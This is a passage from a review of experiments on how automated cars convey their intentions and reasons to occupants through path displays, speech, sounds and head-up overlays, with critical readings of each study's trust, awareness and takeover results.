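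The rise in trust does not by itself show that the graphics worked. Smooth driving alone raised trust in Walker and colleagues' simulator study, and six viewings may fall within the early period when trust normally rises.

Participants in Jansen and colleagues' study also wanted to see the car's intended path and to be able to intervene. The researchers had left the path out because planning often relies on satellite positioning or laser scanning, and their videos lacked such data. However, people can want this information without trusting the car more once they get it. In the 2022 experiment, viewers who had not seen the path also asked for more information about manoeuvres, but those who had seen it trusted the car less.

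### When the car does something odd

Occupants may need an explanation most when the car does something they did not expect. In *What's the Robo-Driver up to?*, Fröhlich, Schatz and colleagues (2019) studied this in a stationary driverless minibus at a public research exhibition. A screen at the front window played a video of the road, with a smaller information display in one corner. In the video, 40 visitors saw the bus brake for a pedestrian and 37 saw it approach a sharp bend. Each visitor watched one scene three times, with the explanation shown as text, as icons or as graphics over a camera image.

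Trust was 0.74 points higher on a five-point scale in the braking scene than in the turning scene, or about 0.8 standard deviations. Visitors also rated the information 0.74 points more helpful when the bus braked. Fröhlich and colleagues concluded that such displays may be needed for exceptional situations like hazards, but less so for route directions.

The design supports this conclusion only weakly. The researchers made the bus turn late to create doubt about whether it had detected the bend. The late turn may have lowered visitors' trust regardless of what the display showed. Nobody watched either scene without a display, so the experiment cannot show in which scene the information helped more. The researchers caution that the result may not apply to a bus that turns when people expect it to.

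Comments from visitors also suggest that the system should present hazards and planned movements together. One visitor found it very clear that the bus had recognised the pedestrian, but wanted the system to add that the bus would brake. Another found the late turn less worrying because the text had mentioned the bend, so the bus seemed unlikely to be ignoring it.

A later experiment did include a comparison group with little information. In *Information vs situation*, Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) showed 206 drivers two stories, told through computer-generated still images and short narrations. In one, another car cut in dangerously on a motorway. In the other, the automated car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street, and a school hidden behind trees came into view only afterwards. Half the participants saw only a navigation screen and the speed, while the others saw a full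 list of the data the car was using and the action it recommended.

The two groups trusted the car about equally at the start of each story. After the unexpected event, the group with more information trusted it more. The effect sizes (rank-biserial correlations) were 0.201 on the motorway and 0.214 in the suburb. A value of 0.2 means that if one person were picked at random from each group, the better-informed one would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. In the suburb, trust fell among people with little information when the car slowed, then recovered once they saw the school. Trust stayed steady among those with more information.

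This pattern matches the prediction drawn from Lee and See's work that an explanation can limit the loss of trust after an awkward but safe manoeuvre. However, more information had little effect on what participants said they would do when they chose, at each stage, among actions ranging from doing nothing to taking control. It made them leave more to the car only during the unexplained slowdown, and made no clear difference on the motorway. The driving situation influenced their choices much more than the amount of information did.

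Tanevska and colleagues' fuller interface contained far more than a path, so the result can't show which part helped. A path alone might not have helped much in the suburban scene, because it would have shown the car continuing straight ahead, and the puzzling part was the car's speed.

### What watching a video leaves out

Online videos work well for comparing designs because everyone sees the same scene and testing a few hundred participants costs little. Researchers can also discover problems, such as a pair of lines that resembles headlights, before anyone builds the display into a car. People can probably judge clutter and clarity reasonably well from a video, even though they are in no danger.

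Trust is harder to study this way because it involves vulnerability, and someone watching at home has nothing to lose. Lindemann and colleagues expect ratings of trust and safety to be generally higher in the laboratory than in a comparable field study. The increase may be larger for some displays than for others, which would make comparisons between them less reliable. People in a moving car can feel it slow down and turn, so a displayed path might give them less new information. They may also be more anxious, which could make them value the path more.

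Comparing results across media does not resolve this yet. Colley and colleagues note that trust averaged 5.33 in an earlier virtual-reality experiment that displayed pedestrians' intentions, but only about 3 in their 2022 video experiment. They suggest that researchers take the medium into account. However, the 2022 experiment used a five-point scale, so the 5.33 must come from a different scale.

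Viewers in these experiments also pay unusually close attention. The Ulm researchers asked participants to watch the whole journey attentively and used software that prevented skipping. On an ordinary trip, a robotaxi passenger may be looking at a phone, and a driver supervising a Level 2 system has to check mirrors and traffic. A path display therefore likely conveys more to the participants watching these videos than it would to people in a car.

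Viewers cannot act on their judgement either. When Fröhlich and colleagues asked visitors whether they would have pressed the emergency button, the average answer was 1.56 on a scale from 1 ("in no case") to 5 ("in every case"). The bus was parked, so pressing the button would have changed nothing. Researchers would need real presses during a ride to find out whether a display prevents unnecessary stops. The bus would also have to fail sometimes for them to find out whether the display prevents necessary stops.

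## Experiments with spoken announcements: what is said and when

In spoken announcements, researchers distinguish "what" messages, which name the car's action ("car is braking"), from "why" messages, which give the reason for it ("obstacle ahead"). Some researchers call "what" messages "how" messages. Either kind can come before or after the car acts.

### Naming the action or the reason

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested 64 Stanford University students in a cut-down Ford Mustang facing three large screens. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically when a hazard such as debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. The voice alert and the braking were about one second apart. Each student drove with one of four versions.

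| Kind of message | What drivers heard | Time to say it at 150 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the sound of braking | – |
| What | "Car is braking." | 1.2 seconds |
| Why | "Obstacle ahead." | 0.8 seconds |
| What and why | "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead." | 2.8 seconds |

Drivers who heard only the action ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, against 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason, a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. Among drivers who did not hear the action, adding the reason made no difference to their steering. Drivers felt best when they heard only the reason and worst when they heard both, although those who heard both drove most safely.

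Koo and colleagues suggest that "car is braking" encourages drivers to leave the situation to the car. The car braked but did not steer, so a driver who also relaxed their steering would drift. Adding the reason directs attention back to the road, which may explain the better steering. But the full sentence takes nearly three seconds to say, so the car was probably braking before the announcement ended. The driver had to listen, look for the obstacle and feel the car slow down at the same time. Koo and colleagues think this overload made people anxious.

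Other explanations are possible. The researchers averaged ratings of "anxious", "annoyed" and "frustrated" into one score, so drivers may have found the longer sentence irritating after hearing it several times. Anxiety could also have made them steer more carefully. The experiment measured neither workload nor gaze, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

The article's conclusions are stronger than its statistics support. Koo and colleagues analysed six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found an effect only on road-edge crossings. The F value for that effect gives a p of about 0.011, which would not be significant after a strict correction for six tests. For feelings, the article reports p < 0.001, but the F value gives about 0.02. The reported averages for feelings also contradict the stated scoring, so only the direction of the effect, as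 described in the text, is usable.

Drivers who heard a reason rated the car about 0.6 standard deviations higher on an index of how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable it seemed. Koo and colleagues treat this index as a sign of trust, although it includes no question about trust and a car that seems dominant may not seem trustworthy. The students were driving throughout, so the results are weak evidence about passengers.

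### When the longer message is the favourite

*Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* (Wang, 2024), a later simulator experiment, found nearly the opposite pattern. Its 39 participants alternated between Level 3 automation and manual driving. While they drove manually, a voice warned them of events eight seconds ahead. One version of the warning described the situation ("Static obstacles in your lane ahead"), another described the consequence ("Your lane will be blocked in 600 feet"), and the fullest version included both.

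The fullest message was the first choice of 21 participants, while 14 chose the message about the situation and 4 chose the one about the consequence. But drivers who heard the fullest message started steering 6.15 seconds after it began, compared with 4.67 seconds with the consequence alone. Wang reports an overall p of 0.006 for steering time, but the F value corresponds to a p of about 0.017, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than reported.

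Drivers may have been slower because they listened to the whole announcement, and the part about the obstacles adds about 2.4 seconds. Wang doubts that length explains the delay, since braking times did not differ significantly. However, average braking times were longer with the fullest version (5.18 seconds) than with the consequence alone (4.39 seconds). Nobody crashed, and speed and lane keeping did not clearly differ, so steering later after an eight-second warning was not necessarily dangerous.

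The difference in how much notice drivers had could explain why the two experiments' results differ. With eight seconds of notice, drivers can hear a full explanation and still have time to act, whereas in Koo and colleagues' emergencies the explanation overlapped with the braking. Testing this idea would require varying both the length of the message and the amount of notice, which neither experiment did.

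People who don't have to drive also seem to like hearing both what the car is doing and why. *Understanding User Needs in Automated Vehicle Explanations* (2025) reports interviews with 17 US drivers who had watched three short videos of an automated car. Five heard only actions, such as "Rerouting", and four of them said they had to work harder to understand the car's behaviour. Five heard only reasons, such as "Severe accident ahead", and three of them had to work out what the car would do next. The five who heard both were positive, although three said that sound and pictures together could become overwhelming in busy places. The remaining two heard nothing and described anxiety or fear.

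These interviews suggest why passengers may find a reason alone less satisfying. An accident ahead could mean that the car will stop, change lanes or take another route, and the passenger has no control over which. In Koo and colleagues' study, the car always braked when it announced "obstacle ahead", so drivers could learn what it would do. But each interviewee experienced only one version, and groups of five are too small to rank the versions reliably.

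### Seven seconds before or one second after

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) directly tested the timing of announcements. In a University of Michigan simulator, 32 people each took four drives of six to eight minutes in a Level 4 car they could not take control of. In each drive, the car responded sensibly to three unexpected events. Every announcement gave both the car's action and the reason for it.

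| Condition | Example of an event | What participants heard |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | A car ahead swerves | Nothing |
| Explanation 7 seconds before the action | An oversized vehicle blocks the road | "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." |
| Explanation within 1 second after the action | A truck ahead stops abruptly | "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." |
| Explanation with a right to refuse | A vehicle ahead flashes its hazard lights | "Vehicle with hazard lights ahead, slow down?" |

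Trust ratings were highest when the explanation came before the action. They were higher than with no explanation (p = 0.013), with an explanation afterwards (p = 0.018) and with a request for permission (p = 0.04). When the researchers averaged the "before" and "after" conditions, explanations had no clear advantage over silence (p = 0.48). Participants also preferred the car that explained its actions beforehand to the silent car and to the one that asked permission. The article lists preference as another advantage of speaking before rather than after, but it reports no significant difference in preference between those two conditions.

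There were no significant differences in anxiety or workload, although the article's discussion says early explanations lowered both. Neither had much room to fall, since anxiety averaged 2.59 on a scale from 1 to 7 and workload 3.50 on a scale from 0 to 20. Explanations might help people more if they are frightened to begin with. In a 2016 experiment by Koo and other colleagues, which Du and colleagues summarise, giving the reason before the car acted lowered anxiety and increased people's sense of control. Those participants were doing part of the driving, so an unexplained intervention could conflict with what they were trying to do.

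Participants rated the car that asked permission as less intelligent than the one that announced its plan (p = 0.041), perhaps because a question such as "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" sounds like an admission that the car can't decide. Yet when participants ranked the four methods by trust at the end, asking permission did about as well as explaining beforehand. People may like having a veto in principle but be less impressed by a car that offers one. The simulated car behaved sensibly every time, so participants had little reason to use the veto.

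As the table shows, each condition had its own events, so the drives differed in more than timing. A truck that stops abruptly may be more unsettling than an oversized vehicle blocking the road, and this could have lowered trust in the "after" condition whatever the voice said. Swapping the events between conditions would have separated the effect of timing from the effect of the events.

Even so, a late message probably has less effect, because by the time it arrives the occupant has already felt the car swerve or slow, may have been startled, and has formed their own explanation. An early message prepares them for the movement. The message "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." takes about 2.4 seconds to say, which leaves more than four seconds to look for the vehicle before the car slows.

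Like a path display, an early announcement is a prediction that the occupant can check against the car's movement. "Changed lanes" describes a movement that has already happened, so the occupant cannot credit the car with carrying out a plan it announced. A reason given afterward may still help the occupant understand the car. Du and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Moritz Körber and colleagues in which explanations after a takeover request did not significantly raise trust, but people felt they better understood the system and the reason for the request.

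Du and colleagues argue that timing explains why earlier experiments disagreed. One experiment with a positive result was Forster, Naujoks and Neukum (2017), *Increasing anthropomorphism and trust in automated driving functions by adding speech output*. Du and colleagues report that its participants rated an interface whose voice explained the coming action higher for trust, usability and human-likeness than interfaces without such explanations. The message contained both an action and a reason, so the experiment does not show which part helped. It also does not show whether the extra trust came from the information or from the voice seeming human.

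An automated vehicle's voice can affect trust separately from what it says. The University of Michigan's *Sound familiar?* (2025) describes a study in which people reported more trust when the vehicle's voice matched their own gender, although a matching voice is not evidence of how well the car drives.

The systematic review *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles* recommends telling users what the car will do and why before it acts. This is consistent with Du and colleagues' results, but the review summarizes existing experiments and does not test them again.

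A more recent experiment suggests that delaying a message does not always reduce trust. For *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) placed 41 people in the passenger seat of a fully automated car in virtual reality. In one version, the car played a message as soon as each event began. In the other, it played some messages at once, delayed some by 20 seconds and left some out, depending on the event and on whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone. Passengers found the selective version less disruptive and its communication more appropriate, but their trust did not differ between the two versions.

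One of the delayed messages was about a blocked drop-off point, and a passenger could still use that information 20 seconds later. An explanation for a lane change is much less useful once the car has changed lanes. This difference may limit how widely Du and colleagues' finding applies. However, the selective version delayed some messages and omitted others, so the result does not isolate the effect of delay.

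### Telling the driver what to do

When a driver may have to act, an announcement can include an instruction as well as an action or a reason. Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*. Thirty people sat in a simulated car that steered and kept its speed on a 70 mph highway but could not go round a stopped vehicle. If one was in their lane, they had to take over, or the car would brake hard at the last moment.

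Meanwhile, participants searched for a letter Q among Os on a touchscreen. They earned a point for each Q they found, but lost 15 for coming within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes and 25 for a collision or an emergency stop. The best scorers won cash, so participants had reason both to search and to watch the road. Everyone drove with all three versions of the announcements.

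| What drivers heard | Trust score | Time spent looking at the road | Time before taking control | Distance from the stopped vehicle when changing lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.8 | 18.0% | 9.1 s | 97 m |
| "Stopped vehicle ahead" | 30.6 | 12.0% | 8.0 s | 130 m |
| "Stopped vehicle ahead", then "Take control now" or "No action needed" | 31.3 | 12.5% | 9.9 s | 85 m |

Both kinds of announcement raised trust and reduced the time people spent looking at the road. Adding the instruction did not raise trust significantly further, but people rated their understanding of the situation higher.

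Petersen and colleagues interpret a longer wait before taking control as a sign of trust, but it also reduces the margin for error. At 70 mph, drivers who received instructions changed lanes with about 2.7 seconds (85 metres) to spare, compared with about 4.2 seconds (130 metres) for those who heard only the warning. The drivers who received instructions took control on average about 0.9 seconds after "Take control now" began, which suggests that many were waiting for it. With the warning alone, the average driver acted about a second before the message was due, so these drivers must have been relying at least partly on their own view of the road.

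The effect on the second task was less clear than the article's abstract suggests. The type of announcement did not by itself change how many letters people found. Drivers who trusted the car more did better on the task, but mainly when they received instructions. This fits the idea that people need both confidence in the car and clear guidance before they can concentrate on something else. But the researchers did not set how much each person trusted the car, so other differences between participants could explain the link.

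A driver who has learned to wait for an instruction would be poorly prepared to react if the system missed a stopped vehicle and gave no instruction. None of these drivers faced that situation.

*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a dataset from a simulator study of 64 people, compares a basic interface with an explanatory one at Level 3 automation. The explanatory interface, which may not have used speech, did not significantly shorten takeover times.

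### Explanations written by language models

The experiments above used stock phrases. A language model can give more specific reasons, but it can easily be too wordy. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a system that explains why the car is not doing what its passenger requested. When a passenger had asked the car to drive fast and it slowed for a traffic light, the model wrote, "I'm slowing down slightly because we're approaching a traffic light just ahead."

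That sentence gives the action and the reason in 12 words. The model then added 16 more words about a smooth stop and the passenger's safety being its "top priority". Read aloud at 150 words a minute, the whole message would take about 11 seconds, four times as long as the fullest message in Koo and colleagues' experiment. At 50 km/h, the car would travel about 155 metres in that time. The reassurance about safety gives no information about what the car has detected or will do.

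The evaluation of this system was qualitative. Its designers judged the explanations useful for larger manoeuvres but found they added little for small speed changes or steady driving. This observation is reasonable, but it does not measure how passengers respond.

*What's Happening* (2025) does report passengers' trust. Its system used a language model to explain a car's actions through voice, text and graphics. Trust rose by more than 8% on average across ordinary driving, poor visibility and emergency braking, and by more than 30% in ordinary driving alone. The larger gain in ordinary driving is surprising, because Fröhlich and colleagues' minibus study had suggested that people need explanations mainly in exceptional situations.

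This result fits the older finding that explanations can raise trust, but it is not evidence that language models write better announcements. The system added speech, text and graphics together, so any of them could have caused the gain. A fairer test would compare a stock phrase with a generated sentence, both accurate and spoken with the same voice and timing. It would also need to measure how soon people understand the message, since a passenger may enjoy a detailed explanation that a driver has no time to hear.

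## Experiments that compare pictures, speech and other sounds

A path display and an announcement can both tell an occupant that the car is about to turn left. Comparing them takes four conditions: no cue, the display alone, the announcement alone, and both together. Suppose average trust is 50 with no cue, 60 with the display, 60 with the announcement and 62 with both. The announcement adds ten points on its own but only two when people already have the display. An experiment without the announcement-only condition would find only the two-point gain, making the announcement look almost useless.

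*Conveying Automated Vehicle 'Intentions'* (Miller, Basantis and Doerzaph, 2019) describes a design with all four conditions for passengers in a real vehicle. *How manoeuvre information via auditory (spatial and beep) and visual UI* (Kim, van Egmond and Happee, 2024) summarises the published results. Rear-seat passengers reported comfort, trust and safety when they heard announcements of the car's manoeuvres, but the announcements did little to direct their attention to the surroundings. Kim and colleagues' own experiment had no sound-only condition, so it shows the effect of adding sound to a screen but not whether sound or a screen is better.

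### A beep for drivers who are typing

Twenty-seven drivers sat in a simulator at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and typed on a tablet in their laps while a Level 3 car drove itself. On each of four drives, the car overtook a slower vehicle, slowed for a traffic jam, moved right to leave the motorway and went through a roundabout. It made no mistakes and never asked the driver to take over.

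On one of four drives, a screen on the centre console showed only that the automation was on. On the other three, it also showed the manoeuvre as text and an image. One of these three drives had no added sound, and another had the same one-second beep before every manoeuvre. The third had spatial sounds, which moved between the cabin's speakers to match the car's movement. The roundabout sound, for example, travelled from the front left to the front right and then to the back right over 13 seconds.

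| Compared with no manoeuvre information | Picture alone | Picture and beep | Picture and spatial sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | No clear rise | Higher on all four questions | Higher on all four questions |
| Situation awareness | Higher for overtaking only | Higher for all four manoeuvres | Higher for all four manoeuvres |
| Overall workload | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
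| Stress | No clear difference | Lower | Lower |
| Drivers who called the sound annoying | – | 1 of 27 | 15 of 27 |

The awareness scores come from questions with right and wrong answers. Both versions with sound led to higher scores than the silent picture on every manoeuvre except the roundabout.

The beep was the same for every manoeuvre, so drivers couldn't tell from it what the car would do. Its benefit probably came from its timing. Eye tracking, which worked for 18 of the drivers, showed that they looked at the road about 5% of the time and at the screen about 4%, or about 17 seconds on a seven-minute drive. A driver who was typing could therefore easily miss a silent picture. These percentages hardly changed when there was sound. The beep may have prompted drivers to look at the right moment without making them look for longer, but total looking time can't confirm this.

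It may also have helped that the four manoeuvres came in the same order on every drive. A driver who had learned the sequence could work out from a beep alone that the roundabout was next, which would not be possible on a real road.

Spatial sounds gave no clear overall advantage over the beep. Awareness was highest with spatial sounds for turning right and slowing down, and highest with the beep for overtaking and the roundabout. Kim and colleagues suggest that spatial sounds work best when they resemble something familiar, such as an indicator. But some scores reached the maximum, so the questions were too easy for a reliable comparison of the two kinds of sound.

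Drivers who disliked the spatial sounds said they lasted too long or were hard to interpret. Twelve other people had tested the sounds beforehand while watching videos and rated them below the midpoint of the annoyance scale. The video test evidently did not predict well how the sounds would affect someone trying to type.

### Speech for drivers who are watching the road

A driver who supervises a Level 2 car has less need for a sound that draws attention to the road. Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Designing user interfaces for partially automated Vehicles*, tested 22 people in the same simulator. Participants kept their hands on the wheel while other vehicles merged in front of them and the car braked or changed lanes in response. Each person drove without a display and with four versions of a display that showed the road from above.

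| Version | Information | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Merging vehicle detected" | Screen |
| 2 | "Merging vehicle detected" | Screen and speech |
| 3 | The same, then "we are slowing down" or "we are changing lane" | Screen |
| 4 | The same, then "we are slowing down" or "we are changing lane" | Screen and speech |

Trust was highest with version 4, which scored above version 1 (p = 0.029) and version 2 (p = 0.025). Neither result meets the article's threshold of 0.005 for these comparisons. They are significant only if the statistics software had already corrected the p-values for the number of comparisons.

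Kim and colleagues conclude that manoeuvre information is particularly effective when drivers hear it. In the direct test of this claim, they report no significant difference in trust between version 4 and version 3, which gave the same information without speech. Version 4 clearly raised trust over having no display and version 3 did not, but this does not show that the two versions differ from each other. The results better support the conclusion that drivers trust the car more when they learn what it will do as well as what it has detected.

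For information about manoeuvres, 9 of the 22 drivers preferred speech alone, 10 preferred speech with the screen, and 3 preferred the screen alone. For detected vehicles, 14 preferred both, 4 preferred speech alone and 4 preferred the screen alone. This difference makes sense because a picture can show where several vehicles are, while a message such as "we are slowing down" is clear without one.

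Drivers looked at the screen for about as long with speech as without it, although multiple-resource theory suggests that listening should leave the eyes free for the road. Because every version with speech also had a screen, the experiment can't show whether drivers would watch the road more if the car only spoke.

The interfaces also had almost no effect on braking. Eight drivers braked at least once with every version, eight never braked, and about the same number braked with each version. All the braking happened in the most dangerous event, in which a vehicle cut in five metres ahead and the car braked hard. Trust depended much more on how close the other vehicle came (η² = 0.81) than on the interface (η² = 0.20). The experiment did not measure workload or test what drivers knew about the situation, so it shows only that they rated the car as more trustworthy.

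Even this effect on ratings may depend on people comparing versions. In a preliminary experiment, each participant drove with only one version. All four interfaces did better than no interface, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Kim and colleagues suspect that differences between individuals hid the effect. Alternatively, seeing the simpler versions may lead people to rate the fullest one higher, and car owners rarely get to compare versions.

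### How much to explain, in text or aloud

In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) showed 340 drivers in the US six short videos in which an automated car did something puzzling, such as stopping abruptly before a pedestrian appeared from behind a bus. They tested three amounts of explanation, based on Endsley's levels of perception, comprehension and projection, and presented them either as text alone or as text that a synthetic voice also read aloud. A control group received no explanation.

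| Explanation | Text in the bus scene | Trust compared with no explanation | Workload compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | "Running pedestrian detected" | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Adds comprehension | "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street" | Higher (p = 0.011) | Higher (p = 0.009) |
| Adds projection | "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" | No clear difference | No clear difference |

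Trust was also higher with the middle version than with the shorter one (p = 0.036) or the longer one (p = 0.047). Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that the shortest message named an object without explaining why it mattered, while the longest added a risk that viewers could already foresee once they knew the pedestrian meant to cross. They think workload rose with the middle version because viewers were actively interpreting the scene, but the longest version contained the same text and did not clearly raise workload.

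Viewers answered questions about the scene better with any of the three versions than with no explanation. The three versions did not differ significantly from one another on this measure, so better awareness can't explain the middle version's lead.

The wording of the longest message, apart from its redundancy, may have lowered trust. "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" is alarming, and it doesn't tell the viewer that the car will stop. One of the six statements in the trust questionnaire was "The situation was risky", and agreement presumably counted against trust. The message could therefore have lowered the score even if viewers thought the car was driving well.

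For the same reason, we can infer little from the result about path displays, which don't show how likely a collision is. A fairer test would have added "The car will wait until the pedestrian has crossed" to the middle version.

Reading the text aloud made no clear difference to trust (p = 0.79). It slightly improved awareness scores (p = 0.040), accounting for less than 1% of their variation. It also made people more satisfied with the longest explanation, which they found less satisfying than the shorter ones when they had to read it themselves.

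These small effects are compatible with the results of the typing experiment in Delft. Avetisyan and colleagues' viewers only watched a short video, so they were unlikely to miss the text. Sound could add much more when drivers were looking at something else. Hamid and colleagues also point out that what people are doing during a ride affects how they receive explanations in different channels. Zhang, Esterwood and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The Impact of Modality, Technology Suspicion, and NDRT Engagement* that it was still unclear whether the channel affects how well explanations work.

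*Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* (Avgousti, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft, compared spoken and written explanations. Thirty-six people took three virtual-reality rides in a Level 5 car. Spoken explanations raised trust more, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so small a sample, this result does not show that the two work equally well.

### A line for where and a voice for why

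Pictures and speech can give different information. *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load* (2024) tested an AI driving coach with 41 people in four groups. Many of those who heard what to do were still unsure and asked to see a line on the road. One said a line could show "how much to go left", which the spoken instructions had not made clear.

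Another group saw the line and heard only the reasons for it. They seemed far more satisfied than the others and did not report feeling overwhelmed. This arrangement uses pictures and speech for what each does well. However, the evidence comes from interviews with small groups of people who were learning to drive better themselves. They needed to know exactly how far to steer, while a passenger may only want to know that the car is about to turn.

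### Passengers who cannot see the display

Speech matters most to people who can't see a screen. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, from July 2026, tested 35 people, 12 of them blind or visually impaired. Each watched or listened to three six-minute videos of a ride in a fully automated car, with the same dashboard but different amounts of sound.

The version with the least sound was meant to include only safety information. The article's list of messages gives it little more than a start and a stop sound, but a summary table also includes warning signals. The middle version added sounds and speech about manoeuvres, delays and the route. The fullest version also described sights along the way and the surroundings at the destination.

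| Rating | Least sound | Middle | Most sound | Significant differences between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 3.10 | 3.97 | 3.94 | Least and middle, least and most |
| Understanding | 12.23 | not given | 15.77 | Least and most |
| Overall situation awareness | 16.49 | 19.69 | 21.37 | None after correction |

Trust rose by almost a point from the version with the least sound to the middle version, but did not rise further with the fullest version. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* suggests that the middle version already gave people enough information. Visually impaired participants found the fullest version less practical than the middle one, although one blind participant wanted still more information, including the car's current speed and how much of the trip was complete.

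The evidence on awareness is weaker. An overall test found that the three versions differed (p = 0.014), but no pairwise difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants also rated their own awareness on a scale that is sensitive to how much information they receive, so longer announcements could raise both the awareness and understanding scores even if people understood no more. Asking participants what the car had just done would have been a better test of awareness.

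Every participant had the same dashboard, so the experiment compared different amounts of sound and did not compare sound with pictures. The separate ratings of the dashboard and the sounds are a better guide to that comparison. Visually impaired people rated the dashboard 3.58 out of 5 and sighted people rated it 4.30 (p = 0.015), even though its designers had used large text and strong contrast. Both groups rated the sounds 4.17.

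A blind passenger would therefore not know what the car was planning if a path display were the only cue. People with some remaining sight might be able to use a thick, high-contrast line, but would struggle with a faint one or one that shows uncertainty only through colour. The Delft drivers looked at the screen 4% of the time, which suggests that sighted passengers looking at their phones would also miss much of the display.

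Replacing the display with speech would exclude other people, such as the drivers discussed in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026), who may not hear an alert. The safest choice is to give essential information both on the display and in speech, and let people turn off the rest.

Sound can also create doubts that a silent car would not. One sighted participant in the 2026 study said the sounds for turns and pedestrians caused anxiety. If people saw a pedestrian but did not promptly hear a sound, they might worry that the car had not detected the person. A missing detection box on a screen could cause the same worry.

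### Cues that are always on

Some experiments include both pictures and speech but can't show the effect of either. In *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, Hunter, Ulwelling and colleagues (2023) studied whether trust in an automated car carries over to a small automated vehicle that drives on pavements. All 48 participants took simulated rides in both, wearing a virtual-reality headset on a moving platform. Throughout the rides, boxes marked pedestrians, traffic lights and other vehicles. When the vehicle had to make a difficult decision, a chime sounded and a voice gave a message such as "yellow light ahead; stopping".

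Trust rose during the experiment, but nobody rode without the cues, so there is no way to know how much it would have risen without them. Among the 24 people who preferred a cautious driving style, most of the rise came between the briefing and the end of a practice drive. That drive had no other vehicles or pedestrians, so the boxes had almost nothing to mark. Getting used to the simulator and seeing the vehicle drive smoothly are more likely causes than the boxes.

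The effect of speech is equally hard to isolate because the voice spoke only during difficult decisions, which only some drives included. Comparing drives with and without speech would therefore also mean comparing difficult drives with easy ones.

In interviews, 14 participants were positive about the voice, while 10 found it barely noticeable, easy to ignore or redundant. These comments could help improve the messages, but they don't show whether people would have trusted the vehicle less without the voice.

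The table shows which conditions each experiment included. "Picture" covers text as well as graphics.

| Experiment | No cue | Picture alone | Sound alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues, Level 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues, Level 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Avetisyan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* | No | No | No | Yes, with three amounts of sound |
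| Hunter and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |

Hunter and colleagues could have measured the effect of speech by switching it off for half the participants while keeping the difficult events the same. They would have needed more people, because their 48 participants were already split into eight groups of six.

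## Experiments in which the car or its message is wrong

Some researchers test whether a cue calibrates trust by making a simulated car plan a dangerous manoeuvre and then display the plan. Others let the car drive perfectly but make it give a wrong message.

### Six failures without a warning

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 drivers in a moving simulator in Guangzhou, China. A Level 2 car took each driver round a city loop and failed six times without warning. Once it did not detect a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board, and another time it headed for roadworks. Three of the hazards were in plain view, and three were at first hidden behind objects such as a parked car. Half the drivers drove by day and half by night.

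Each driver used one of four versions of an augmented-reality head-up display, with only 12 drivers per version. One version had no overlay, and another put boxes around everything the car had detected. A third showed the car's plan for the next three to five seconds as a green line with a shaded stopping area, and the fourth combined the boxes and the line. During a failure, the hazard had no box, the line ran into it, or both. All drivers had practised on one silent failure beforehand, so they knew the car could fail.

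After each event, they rated their trust in the car, their awareness of the situation and how safe they felt.

| Compared with no overlay | Boxes | Path | Boxes and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | No clear difference | 15.5 points higher | 20.8 points higher |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 0.61 points higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Perceived safety | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

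Trust ratings ranged from 0 to 91. The two increases are about 0.6 and 0.8 standard deviations, but both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the path alone runs from about 2 to 29 points.

Drivers with boxes alone also rated their awareness 0.45 points higher than drivers with boxes and a path did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combined display showed too much information. That is plausible, but the experiment included no workload rating to confirm it.

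The displays did not differ significantly in how often drivers took over in time (p = 0.2). The article reports 218 outcomes, 186 of them successful takeovers, although 48 drivers with six events each would produce 288. Daylight and whether the hazard was visible mattered far more than the display. In the researchers' model, the odds of a successful takeover were about 15 times higher by day than at night, and about nine times higher for visible hazards than for hidden ones.

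The displays may still have been useful. Wang and colleagues calculated that their experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. With just 32 missed takeovers across four groups, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a worthwhile improvement.

### An indirect effect through awareness

Wang and colleagues also ran a path analysis, a statistical model that estimates a chain of effects, in this case from the display to awareness and from awareness to a successful takeover. Multiplying the estimates for the two links gives the indirect effect. For boxes, this is 0.840 × 0.512, or about 0.43, on a scale that has no everyday unit. The model also estimates a direct effect, any influence of the display on takeover success that does not pass through awareness.

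| Display | Indirect effect through awareness | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Path | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Boxes and path | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

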